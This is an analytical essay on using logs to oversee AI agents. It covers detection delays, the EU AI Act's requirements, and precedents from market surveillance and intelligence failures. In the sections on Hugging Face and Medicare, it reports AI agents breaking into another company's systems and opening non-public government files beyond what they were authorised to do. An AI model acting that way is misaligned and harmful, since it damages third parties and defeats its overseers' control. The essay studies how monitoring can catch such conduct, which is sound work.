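Stopping harm is the only use of a log that requires a person or program to read it while the agents are still working. For the other uses, a slow reader can be good enough, but each also requires action beyond reading. Shi and DiFranzo treat a log as evidence in a procedure where somebody can question those responsible and require a correction. A passenger whose booking an agent wrongly cancelled may be unable to start that procedure, because the company holds the log and she has no reference number for the action.

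### The damage window

Suppose that all the example firm's agents share a fault. The number of actions they take before the firm stops them is

damage window = actions per day × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

The detection delay is the time the firm takes to notice the fault. If the firm notices after seven days and stops the agents at once, they will have taken 350,000 actions, at 50,000 a day. If managers need another day to decide and half a day to halt every agent, the total is 425,000. Doubling the number of agents doubles that total, so the firm would have to halve the total time to keep it the same.

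These actions may not all be harmful. If the fault makes one action in 1,000 harmful, 350 of the first 350,000 will be harmful, and a complete log at least makes it possible to find them.

Noticing the fault after one day instead of seven would cut the total from 425,000 actions to 125,000. The agents would take 75,000 of those while the firm decided what to do and halted them. A firm that has already improved its detection may therefore gain more by deciding in advance who can stop the agents and testing that the stop works.

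### Undoing actions and buying time

The window matters less if the firm can reverse what happened in it. Suppose the fault makes agents issue 1,000 wrong refunds a day, each of $100, for seven days. The firm could cap its total refunds at $20,000 a day, or hold each refund for five days before the money leaves. A hold longer than the damage window prevents the whole loss, and a shorter one protects only the most recent payments:

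| Control | Largest loss the firm can't recall |
|---|---|
| None | $700,000 |
| Cap of $20,000 a day | $140,000 |
| Five-day hold | $200,000 |
| Both | $40,000 |

The cap works even if nobody reads anything, but it also blocks valid refunds on a busy day. The hold helps only if someone finds the fault before the money leaves, and it makes honest customers wait five days. Reversing 7,000 wrong refunds at three minutes each would occupy the five reviewers for almost 12 days.

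An email that reveals a customer's medical history is different, because the recipient can read it within seconds. The firm can apologise and pay compensation, but it can't make the recipient forget. Even an action that looks reversible may have a part that can't be undone. Shi and DiFranzo point out that restoring a set of files doesn't recall a message an agent has already sent, and that a check placed after a payment or message "records consent too late".

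Irreversible actions therefore have to be checked before they run. OpenAI has used an AI monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' work after the fact. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, the company expects substantially greater security benefits as review approaches real time, and its long-term plan is to block actions before they run. This could cut the time to notice to zero for faults the monitor recognises. The damage window for other faults would still depend on how soon somebody found them.

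### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack ran from July 11 to July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 163 an hour. That period must include some activity before July 11. At this rate, agents would take about 160 more actions if a responder acted an hour after the first alert, and about 7,800 more if the responder waited out a 48-hour weekend. The agents did spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

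Hugging Face's log was very useful for reconstructing the attack. AI systems analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. But when the company published its account on July 16, it still didn't know who was responsible or which model had powered the attack.

OpenAI didn't know either, and the two companies could only make sense of their records by combining them. OpenAI's technical report says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, but the company had no reason yet to connect it with the attack. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems.

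The attack had been over for a week by then, but the alert helped OpenAI stop agents that were still gaining access to its own systems. Responders closed some of the agents' routes within hours, and the company had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models by July 23. It found and stopped one more version on July 29, ten days after the alert. A firm that runs many copies and versions of a model can take days to halt them all.

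People had also noticed an earlier problem. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI withdrew the compromised credentials and repaired the weakness, but its timeline dates both the completed rebuild and the agents' return to the internet to July 8. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. If engineers saw the outage mainly as a fault in the service, they could have responded promptly and still left the agents running.

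On August 26, 44 days after the attack ended, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and the research firm Redwood Research published 91 pages on the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked the two outside groups to examine only July 7 to July 13. A month later, the company was still trying to establish the full scope of its agents' unauthorised activity, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). Such long delays matter much less for learning from an attack than for stopping one.

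### The Medicare files

Another OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending, opened non-public files on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. This happened on June 18 in the United States and June 19 in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government later released to parliament. In Australian time, the stages were:

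| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and records the incident | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the site | To September 10 | At least 29 days |
| The agency notices the email | To September 11 | Almost 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the site offline | To September 15 | 4 days |

The whole sequence took 88 days. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had kept its access or opened patients' records, but the weakness remained open, and somebody else could have used it.

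OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, which it discovered while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then knew about the incident for another month before telling those affected. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said he now thought it "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

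Early warnings also take up their recipients' attention. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and tended to attract hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about incidents. If AI companies report every suspicion, agencies will have to sort more false alarms from real ones. That extra work seems reasonable when a weakness may still be open, but the warnings need a better channel than a shared inbox.

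The Australian agency had its own logs, which became useful once its staff knew what to look for. After the email arrived, they used the logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Whether logging is really cheap

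So far, we have assumed that recording an action costs almost nothing, which is reasonable for the example firm. If each action takes up a megabyte, which is generous for text, a year of logs is about 18 terabytes. Storing them would cost about $365 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, while the reviewers cost $1,800 a day.

Log volumes are far greater at the largest companies. OpenAI was taking in petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of log data a day in mid-2025, and the amount was growing by more than 20% a month, according to ClickHouse (2025), which sells the database OpenAI uses for these logs. At that rate, the volume would grow almost ninefold in a year.

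Searching the records can cost much more than storing them. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review of past agent activity covers about 50 petabytes, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. That is about $15 million a month, compared with about $1 million a month to store those records at the same assumed storage price. The company expects the review to take months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

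*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that a bank which logged every reasoning step and tool call would find the cost of retaining and processing the data impractical. The paper gives no figure for storage, and the example firm's numbers suggest that processing is the greater difficulty. It recommends logging in less detail and watching high-stakes work more closely. It cites computer networks, where operators may record one packet of data in 1,000. This works well for measuring traffic. But if the example firm kept one action in 1,000, it would have a 99.9% chance of losing the record of any particular wrong payment, so it should keep full records at least of actions that move money or disclose data.

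Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. A bank's log of how its agents check new customers would contain identity documents and credit histories, and a thief could steal them from the log instead of the original files. Hugging Face analysed its log with a model on its own computers, partly because commercial models had refused to process the attack data. Running the model there also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for such records that includes, from the start, rules on who can read them and for how long.

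A shared format would also help when one task passes through several companies. Suppose a customer's agent orders goods from a shop's agent, which uses a delivery firm and a bank. If each of the four has a usable record of its part in 90% of cases, independently of the others, an investigator can follow the whole chain in only about 66%. The investigator also needs a way to match the records to the same transaction.

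Even a perfect match may not identify who has to pay for the harm. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this the legal attribution gap. Current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company. The gap is real, though they are promoting their own design, and it would do little about agents whose owners don't register them.

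### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats record-keeping and oversight as separate requirements. Under Article 12, AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, who supply the systems, and deployers, who use them, must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. In October 2026, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests from as far back as November 2025. A company that kept logs for only six months would have lost about the first five months of that period.

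Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect problems, disregard its output and stop it. Providers must also make overseers aware of their own tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how the system operates and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

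Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products. Even then, many agents won't be covered. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that issues refunds probably wouldn't.

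The Act sets no minimum share of actions that people must examine and no general deadline for reading a log. A firm could therefore meet the record-keeping duty with logs that nobody reads. The ability to stop a system quickly helps only after someone notices a reason to stop it.

### When a signature assigns blame

A firm may try to prove that it has human oversight by having an employee sign off on its agents' actions, even when the actions come too fast for anyone to verify. After an accident, the signature is easy to find, but the decision to give one person thousands of actions to approve may be in an old budget or not written down at all.

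Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which one company develops the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it. The employee who signs usually works for the third company and may know little about choices the other two made. Holding that employee responsible for a hidden fault in the model wouldn't compensate a victim or correct the fault.

The State of California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The court may reject these allegations, but they concern the organisation that decided how to run and watch the agents, not the person on duty when an alert arrived.

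A signature is better evidence of responsibility if the log also records what the employee saw, how long they had, whether they could stop the action and when it took effect. If a payment left at 10:02 and the approval screen opened at 10:40, the signature shows only that the employee learned of the payment afterwards. These details would cost almost nothing to store. Managers may still be reluctant to keep them, because the records could show that nobody had time to stop an action and that the managers had set the pace of work.

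## Market surveillance of high-frequency trading

Financial market regulators have worked for decades with records that nobody could read in full, and their experience is probably the closest precedent for overseeing AI agents. High-frequency trading firms run programs that send, change and cancel orders in millionths of a second, so no person can approve each one. American rules require brokers and exchanges to record every order for shares and listed options.

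### What an order record holds

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. Its record begins when a customer or firm creates it, and gains an entry whenever a broker passes it on, someone cancels it or changes its price or size, or some of it trades. Each entry has a time and an identifier that links it to the order's other entries.

Spoofing is a form of manipulation in which a trader enters orders that he means to cancel, so that others misjudge how many people want to buy or sell. In layering, he spreads such orders over several prices. Suppose a share trades at $100:

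| Time | What the spoofer does | In a list of completed trades? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | Offers 20,000 shares at $101 | No |
| 10:00:00.6 | Lowers the offer to $100 as the price falls to $99 | No |
| 10:00:00.9 | Buys 500 shares at $99 | Yes |
| 10:00:01.0 | Cancels the offer | No |

Other traders see what looks like a large seller and lower their own prices. The spoofer buys 500 shares at the lower price and cancels the offer. The price then recovers, and the spoofer has gained $500. A list of completed trades contains only an ordinary purchase of 500 shares.

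To find spoofing in the full record, an investigator has to gather one trader's orders, which may have gone through several brokers, and rebuild the order book (the list of all waiting orders) as others saw it at each moment. Honest firms also cancel many orders, because they update their quotes whenever the market moves. The investigator therefore needs a pattern over many trades, and often messages or program code, to show that the trader placed large orders without wanting them to go through. Software can search for a pattern, but a person has to choose the pattern and judge what the trader intended.

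### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The official account of the 2010 flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of its summary.

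Prices had been falling all day because of the Greek debt crisis. In the afternoon, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% |
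| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7% in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic rule at the exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| After 2:45 | Some individual shares trade as low as one cent or as high as $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This worked badly because high-frequency firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 15-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. If such trading raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program would raise its own sales from 900 to 2,700, even though no new buyer had arrived. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The same company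 had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, when people entered some of the orders and programs that took price and time into account entered the others.

### How Sarao came to notice

SEC and CFTC staff produced a preliminary report within 12 days, according to the *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). The full report took nearly five months. On April 21, 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader whom American authorities accused of contributing to the crash (National Law Review, 2015). The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) alleges that he had been using an automated system to spoof the E-Mini market on and off since at least April 2010, and was still doing so.

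The investigators in 2010 could have found Sarao. James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, recalled in Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) that they had the exchange's entire order book but didn't look for spoofing. They weren't used to such data and called the exchange daily to ask how to interpret it. Andrei Kirilenko, who co-wrote the report, told Bloomberg that the analysis of these futures relied mainly on completed trades, which left out the orders Sarao had cancelled.

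According to the case against Sarao, as quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, he modified orders for more than 20 million lots (contracts) on the day of the crash, while everyone else in the market together modified fewer than 19 million. Themis argues that investigators could have traced his orders through the code that identified him as their sender. A program that ranked traders by how much they modified would have put him first. That measure is easier to choose in hindsight, because investigators could rank traders on hundreds of measures, and an innocent trader might come first on most of them.

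The CME had noticed enough to question Sarao. News Sniffer's *Trader Arrested in Manipulation That Contributed to 2010 ‘Flash Crash’* quotes a 2010 email in which he wrote that he had answered the exchange's questions by telling it to "kiss my ass". The article also notes that exchanges earn money from the members they police, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The CME declined to comment during the inquiry.

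According to the whistleblower's lawyers at Hagens Berman, the government found Sarao through their client, who had spent hundreds of hours analysing data before going to the CFTC. The firm has an interest in stressing its client's part, but the news report gives the same account. Consultants for the prosecution then examined the order book with a specific suspicion to test.

### The dispute over causes

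Sarao settled the CFTC's case in November 2016. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he had to pay more than $38 million and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on several days, including May 6. This was not an admission that he caused the crash.

The argument that Nav Sarao contributed to the crash rests on the size of his orders, which made up 20% to 29% of all the E-Mini contracts on offer for over two hours. Terence Hendershott, a finance professor who wrote an expert report for the CFTC, concluded that the orders contributed to the conditions that regulators blamed for the shortage of buyers. But that series of orders ended at 1:40 p.m. in Chicago (2:40 in New York), a minute before the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC also accused Sarao of spoofing over several years, and no comparable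 crash occurred on his other trading days. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, which quotes Hendershott's report, leaves open whether Sarao contributed meaningfully.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought there was "no one culprit". *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) attributes the crash to a nervous market, a shortage of buyers and one very large automated sale. Sarao's orders could have made such a market more fragile without being enough to cause the crash, and nobody can test what would have happened without them. Whatever his share of the blame, a five-month investigation of that single day failed to detect that he was manipulating prices.

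### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database of orders across all the American stock and options markets, and in 2012 it adopted the requirement as Rule 613. At the time, investigators had to piece together data from separate exchanges and brokers, and their main system for requesting trading data, the "electronic blue sheets", covered only completed trades. The exchanges announced in July 2024 that the new database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), was fully in place. It doesn't cover futures, so it wouldn't have recorded Sarao's E-Mini orders.

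The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how each company that handles an order reports its own part, and how the audit trail's operator joins the parts into one history by matching their identifiers. This solves a problem that investigators of AI agents also face when a task passes through several companies. Often both the sender and the receiver of an order report it. Trading firms want to drop some of these reports as duplicates, but a second report lets the operator check one company's account against another's.

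The SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to take in 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion, or about 611 billion per trading day. Keeping up would take about 28 million people, each reading one record a second for six hours a day. Part of the growth comes from programs that quote prices for options. Their median daily number of quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to about 244 billion in March 2025.

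The cost has also exceeded the forecast. In 2016, the SEC estimated $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million and the budget for 2026 is about $156 million. At the 2024 volume, the 2026 budget comes to roughly $1 per million records. Recording an order is still extremely cheap, but there are so many orders that the total cost has become a political issue.

Regulators can't use the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to stop anything in progress. Companies have until 8 a.m. on the day after a trade to report it. Regulators get the raw data by 8 a.m. the following day, and corrected, linked data six days after the trade.

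Only authorised staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, may query the database, and only for regulatory purposes. It no longer includes customers' names. The SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) explains that thieves could use such details to impersonate customers. Investigators can still follow one customer's trading through an anonymous number, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is.

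It is hard to judge how much the CAT has added to enforcement. The SEC reports that regulators use CAT order data to investigate layering and spoofing, which blue sheets can't reveal. According to *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026), the exchanges told the agency in June 2026 that there was "no realistic fallback". Both claims come from bodies that run and use the database, so better evidence would be a count of cases that began with a CAT search and that a tip or an older system would have missed.

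Critics of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) object to its cost, privacy risk and legal basis. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) argues that Congress never authorised the CAT and that its funding amounts to a tax on investors. National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025) explains that a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement in July 2025, partly because it let the exchanges pass all their costs to brokers while keeping control of the system. Exchanges have little reason to limit costs when they can decide how much to record and make others pay for it.

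In March 2026, the SEC approved an interim arrangement that splits the cost evenly between the exchange and the buyer's and seller's brokers. The trading firm Citadel Securities and a brokers' association challenged it in court, with support from the Cato Institute (2026). On November 20, the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal Rule 613, take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Companies would still report substantially the same information. According to *Letting the CAT in*, by the law firm Katten, the SEC concluded that the database was necessary but that ownership by 29 organisations had made it hard to run. Existing duties stay in force while the proposal is pending.

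### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a faulty software installation at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The error lasted about 45 minutes, cost the firm more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

According to Advisor.ca's summary of the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails before the market opened. The emails named the faulty router and identified an error, but nobody acted on them that morning. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and each recipient could assume that a colleague would deal with them. The neglect is easier to understand if the same employees received many harmless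 messages of this kind, for the same reasons as in any overloaded alert system.

Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool but hadn't connected it to the system that sent orders. Orders kept going out while technicians looked for the cause, and Knight ended up with several billion dollars of shares it didn't want. If these positions grew steadily to $4.5 billion, an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after one minute, without anyone having to understand the fault.

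### Controls that act in time

American brokers already had a duty to set such limits. According to Mondaq, the SEC's market access rule, in force since 2011, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule. The $12 million penalty was small compared with the $460 million Knight lost, and the risk of such a loss was already a strong reason to connect its limits.

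Other controls apply to the whole market. After the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. American markets now also use price bands, which block trades outside a set range but let others continue. For example, nobody could sell a share for a cent if its band were 10% either side of $40.

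The five-second pause in E-Mini trading on May 6 is the best-known evidence that halts work. The price stopped falling as soon as trading resumed, then rose even though the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. Buyers must have returned, which is what a pause is meant to allow. But this was a single event, and the fall might have ended without the pause. A halt's usefulness also depends on the threshold chosen for it. The market-wide circuit breakers didn't trigger that day, though the S&P 500 was down 8.6% at one point, according to slides from the SEC (2010).

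Halts can also do harm. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and many did so at about 2:45. Each pause was sensible for the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed the buyers, and some shares then traded at absurd prices. Some firms switched to trading by hand and had to limit themselves to a few shares because volume had risen almost tenfold. Staff learned about these decisions by interviewing the firms, since the trading data didn't show why a buyer had withdrawn.

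After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. This undid much of the damage, but the possibility of cancellation had made firms reluctant to trade. A firm that bought one share and sold another as a hedge could be left with only one of the two trades if the other was cancelled. Regulators later set clearer rules so that firms would know in advance which trades would be cancelled.

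### How far the comparison holds

Overseeing AI agents is in one respect easier than regulating a market. A firm can read its agents' instructions, retest the agents on the same case and switch them off, all without having to prove intent. A market regulator oversees traders it doesn't employ, some of whom are trying to deceive it.

The controls that worked quickly in markets, however, depend on features that most office work lacks. A trader's program can do only a few things to an order, such as enter, change or cancel it. Each order entered has a price and a quantity, so software can check both against limits or compare the price with what it was a second earlier. The example firm's daily cap on refunds works the same way, and the firm could also pause all payments if their number suddenly jumped.

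But its agents also write letters, change records and settle complaints. No market price reveals that a letter misstates a customer's rights, and a letter can't be "10% away from normal". A sudden rise in the number of letters might be a useful warning, but a thousand letters sent at the usual rate could all contain the same mistake. A person or an automated reviewer could find it only by reading at least one of them and knowing what the customer was entitled to.

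## Intelligence agencies that collect more than they can analyse

Intelligence agencies also depend on text that software can't check against a price or a limit. An intercepted message is useful only if someone works out what it means, and the largest agencies have long collected more messages than their staff could read. After an agency fails to prevent an attack, official inquiries often establish what its staff did with the records they already had.

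### From collection to a decision

Information passes through several stages before anyone acts on it:

1. Collection: an agency intercepts a message, or an officer writes down what a source said.
2. Processing: specialists decrypt the message and file it in a readable form.
3. Translation, if the message is in a foreign language.
4. Analysis: someone reads it, judges its importance and compares it with other reports.
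5. Dissemination: the agency sends a report to others who may need it.
6. Decision: an official acts, for example by cancelling a visa.

A queue forms before any stage that receives more than it can handle. Suppose an agency collects 10,000 foreign messages a day. Its translators translate 1,000 of them, and its analysts read 500 of the translations. If the agency doubles its collection, analysts still read 500 messages, which is 2.5% of the total instead of 5%. If it doubles the number of translators instead, the pile of unread translations grows by 1,500 a day instead of 500. The number of messages read would increase only if the agency added analysts.

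Agencies rank messages, so the ones they skip should matter less than the ones they read. The harm from collecting more than they can read therefore depends on how good the ranking is.

### Wohlstetter and Betts on surprise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied why Japan's attack surprised the United States in December 1941, even though American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. She distinguished signals, which are pieces of evidence that point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading material around them. In her view, officials had plenty of relevant evidence but far more that was irrelevant.

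In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. After the attack, this looked like a request for targets. But at the time, Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and many officials expected Japan to attack in Southeast Asia. Noise in Wohlstetter's sense therefore includes good evidence for other dangers as well as a large number of messages. People's expectations also affect which evidence they notice.

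The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable, partly because the remedies have side effects. An agency that issues warnings on weaker evidence will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and each false alarm makes officials less likely to believe the next warning. In May 1973, Israel mobilised some of its forces against an Egyptian attack that didn't come. This probably made its leaders more reluctant to mobilise in October, just before Egypt and Syria attacked. The example firm's reviewers had more false alarms than they could examine, but officials in Betts's account may ignore a warning even when they have time to read it.

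### Two messages on September 10, 2001

The day before al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, picked up two messages in Arabic. CBS News gives their key phrases as "tomorrow is zero hour" and "the match begins tomorrow", though other accounts word them slightly differently. Translators didn't reach them until September 12.

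The NSA intercepted al-Qa'ida messages on 10 September 2001 but did not read them until after the attacks, apparently because they were waiting to be translated. Buncombe (2002), in *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September*, reports that the messages were classed as "high priority" but not "top priority", so others presumably came first. With more translators, the NSA might have read them before the attacks.

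It is much less likely that a faster translation would have prevented the attacks. The messages gave no time, place or method, and officials told CNN (2002) that they didn't consider the messages actionable. Vague warnings were also common that year. The News International's *WTC attacks*, which draws on the journalist James Bamford, counts at least 33 intercepts from May to July that suggested an attack might be imminent, or about one every three days. An official who read another such warning on the evening of September 10 would have had a few hours to act and no indication of which flights to stop.

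The volume of messages may therefore explain why translators read them late, but it explains little of why the attacks succeeded. Poor sharing between departments is a more likely cause. According to a White House review (2010), departments at that time faced "formidable barriers to information sharing", and no single body brought together their expertise and data.

### Eighteen messages before the Fort Hood shooting

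On November 5, 2009, Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a base in Texas. During the previous year he had sent 16 messages to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric in Yemen, and received two replies. The FBI was investigating Aulaqi and had obtained all 18 messages. The Webster Commission, led by a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, published its findings in 2012.

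One agent and one analyst in San Diego reviewed the material from the Aulaqi investigation. By the day of the shooting they had received 29,041 documents, which the analyst called a "crushing volume". They received an average of 70 to 75 per working day, and at times over 130. The agent spent about three hours a day reviewing them, and the analyst spent about 40% of his time.

In one study the commission cites, reviewers judged about 21.5 documents an hour. At that speed, one person could review about 65 documents in three hours, almost enough to keep up on an average day but far too few on the worst ones. The two men sometimes divided the work and sometimes both read everything. Between them they reviewed all of Hasan's messages.

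They also noticed the first message, in which Hasan asked whether Aulaqi would consider Muslim soldiers who had attacked their American comrades to be martyrs if they died. The San Diego office sent the FBI's Washington office a lead, a request to look into Hasan.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego identifies Hasan and sends the lead | December 17, 2008 to January 7, 2009 | 21 |
| A supervisor in Washington assigns it | To February 25 | 49 |
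| Washington checks Hasan and replies | To May 27 | 91 |

After five months, the FBI's Washington office had checked only some records. Hasan's army personnel file contained praise for his research on Islam, so the investigator concluded that the messages were part of that research and decided against an interview. He didn't look for further messages in the FBI's database of intercepts because he didn't know the database existed. The San Diego office thought the check was inadequate but took no further action. Each office believed the other was responsible for the lead.

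Meanwhile, the reviewers in San Diego failed to connect Hasan's later messages with the first. Until February 2009, they could link a new message to an older one only by searching or by using memory or notes. The analyst kept a spreadsheet of names but hadn't added Hasan's. On May 31, Hasan wrote that it might be acceptable for a suicide bomber to target soldiers even if the attack also killed innocent people. The agent marked the message "of no interest" because Hasan seemed to be describing someone else's opinion.

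The commission isn't consistent about how much the workload mattered. It lists workload first among the main reasons Washington's check was "belated, incomplete, and rushed", but later says it can't assess how much workload contributed. Volume probably explains much of the failure to link the messages, since a name is easier to remember among 80 documents than among 8,000. It may also explain some of the delay in Washington, though the office was also busy with threats to President Obama's inauguration. It explains little of the decision not to interview Hasan, which was based on two messages and a misleading file.

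Other explanations fit that decision better. The investigator had no access to files in which Hasan's local commanders had recorded problems with him. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee also found that FBI training didn't adequately cover the ideology of violent Islamist extremism, which may have made an innocent reading of the messages more likely.

### The attempted bombing of Flight 253

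On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner as it descended towards Detroit. The bomb caught fire but didn't explode. Five weeks earlier, his father had told American embassy officers in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to travel to Yemen. Other reports contained fragments of information about a man, almost certainly Abdulmutallab, who had links to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

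Three official reviews reached different conclusions about what went wrong. The White House review found that the clues were fragmentary and buried in a large volume of other data, but it mainly blamed analysts for failing to connect them and the lack of anyone responsible for following the threat through. It also concluded that poor information sharing did not appear to have contributed, because the relevant analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could see the reports.

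The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure, several of which concern information sharing. The CIA didn't circulate a key report until after the attack, and an FBI analyst couldn't open relevant reports because her computer profile was misconfigured. These sharing failures are compatible with a failure of analysis. The analysts who had access may have missed the connection, while the sharing failures excluded other people who might have made it.

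The Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010) gives the most weight to the volume of messages. The panel's four members, led by a former deputy director of the CIA, applied Wohlstetter's terms to the case, describing signals "deeply submerged" among thousands of messages a day. They thought it too simple to call this a failure to connect the dots, but concluded that the reports deserved more attention than they received.

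Volume probably explains more of this failure than of the other two, but poor search tools made it much worse. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*, analysts at the counterterrorism center had more than 28 separate databases and systems, most with their own log-on. If each search took five minutes, checking one name in all of them would take at least two hours and 20 minutes. A State Department officer left one letter out of Abdulmutallab's name, and the search failed to show that he had a valid American visa. The review panel thought a focused search could have reduced the reports to a manageable number.

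Wrong assumptions also mattered, and they can mislead even an analyst who has read every report. Analysts expected al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen to attack Americans in Yemen, and the Senate committee found they weren't looking for a plot against the United States itself. The review panel thought some reports may have got little attention because they seemed to confirm the danger in Yemen.

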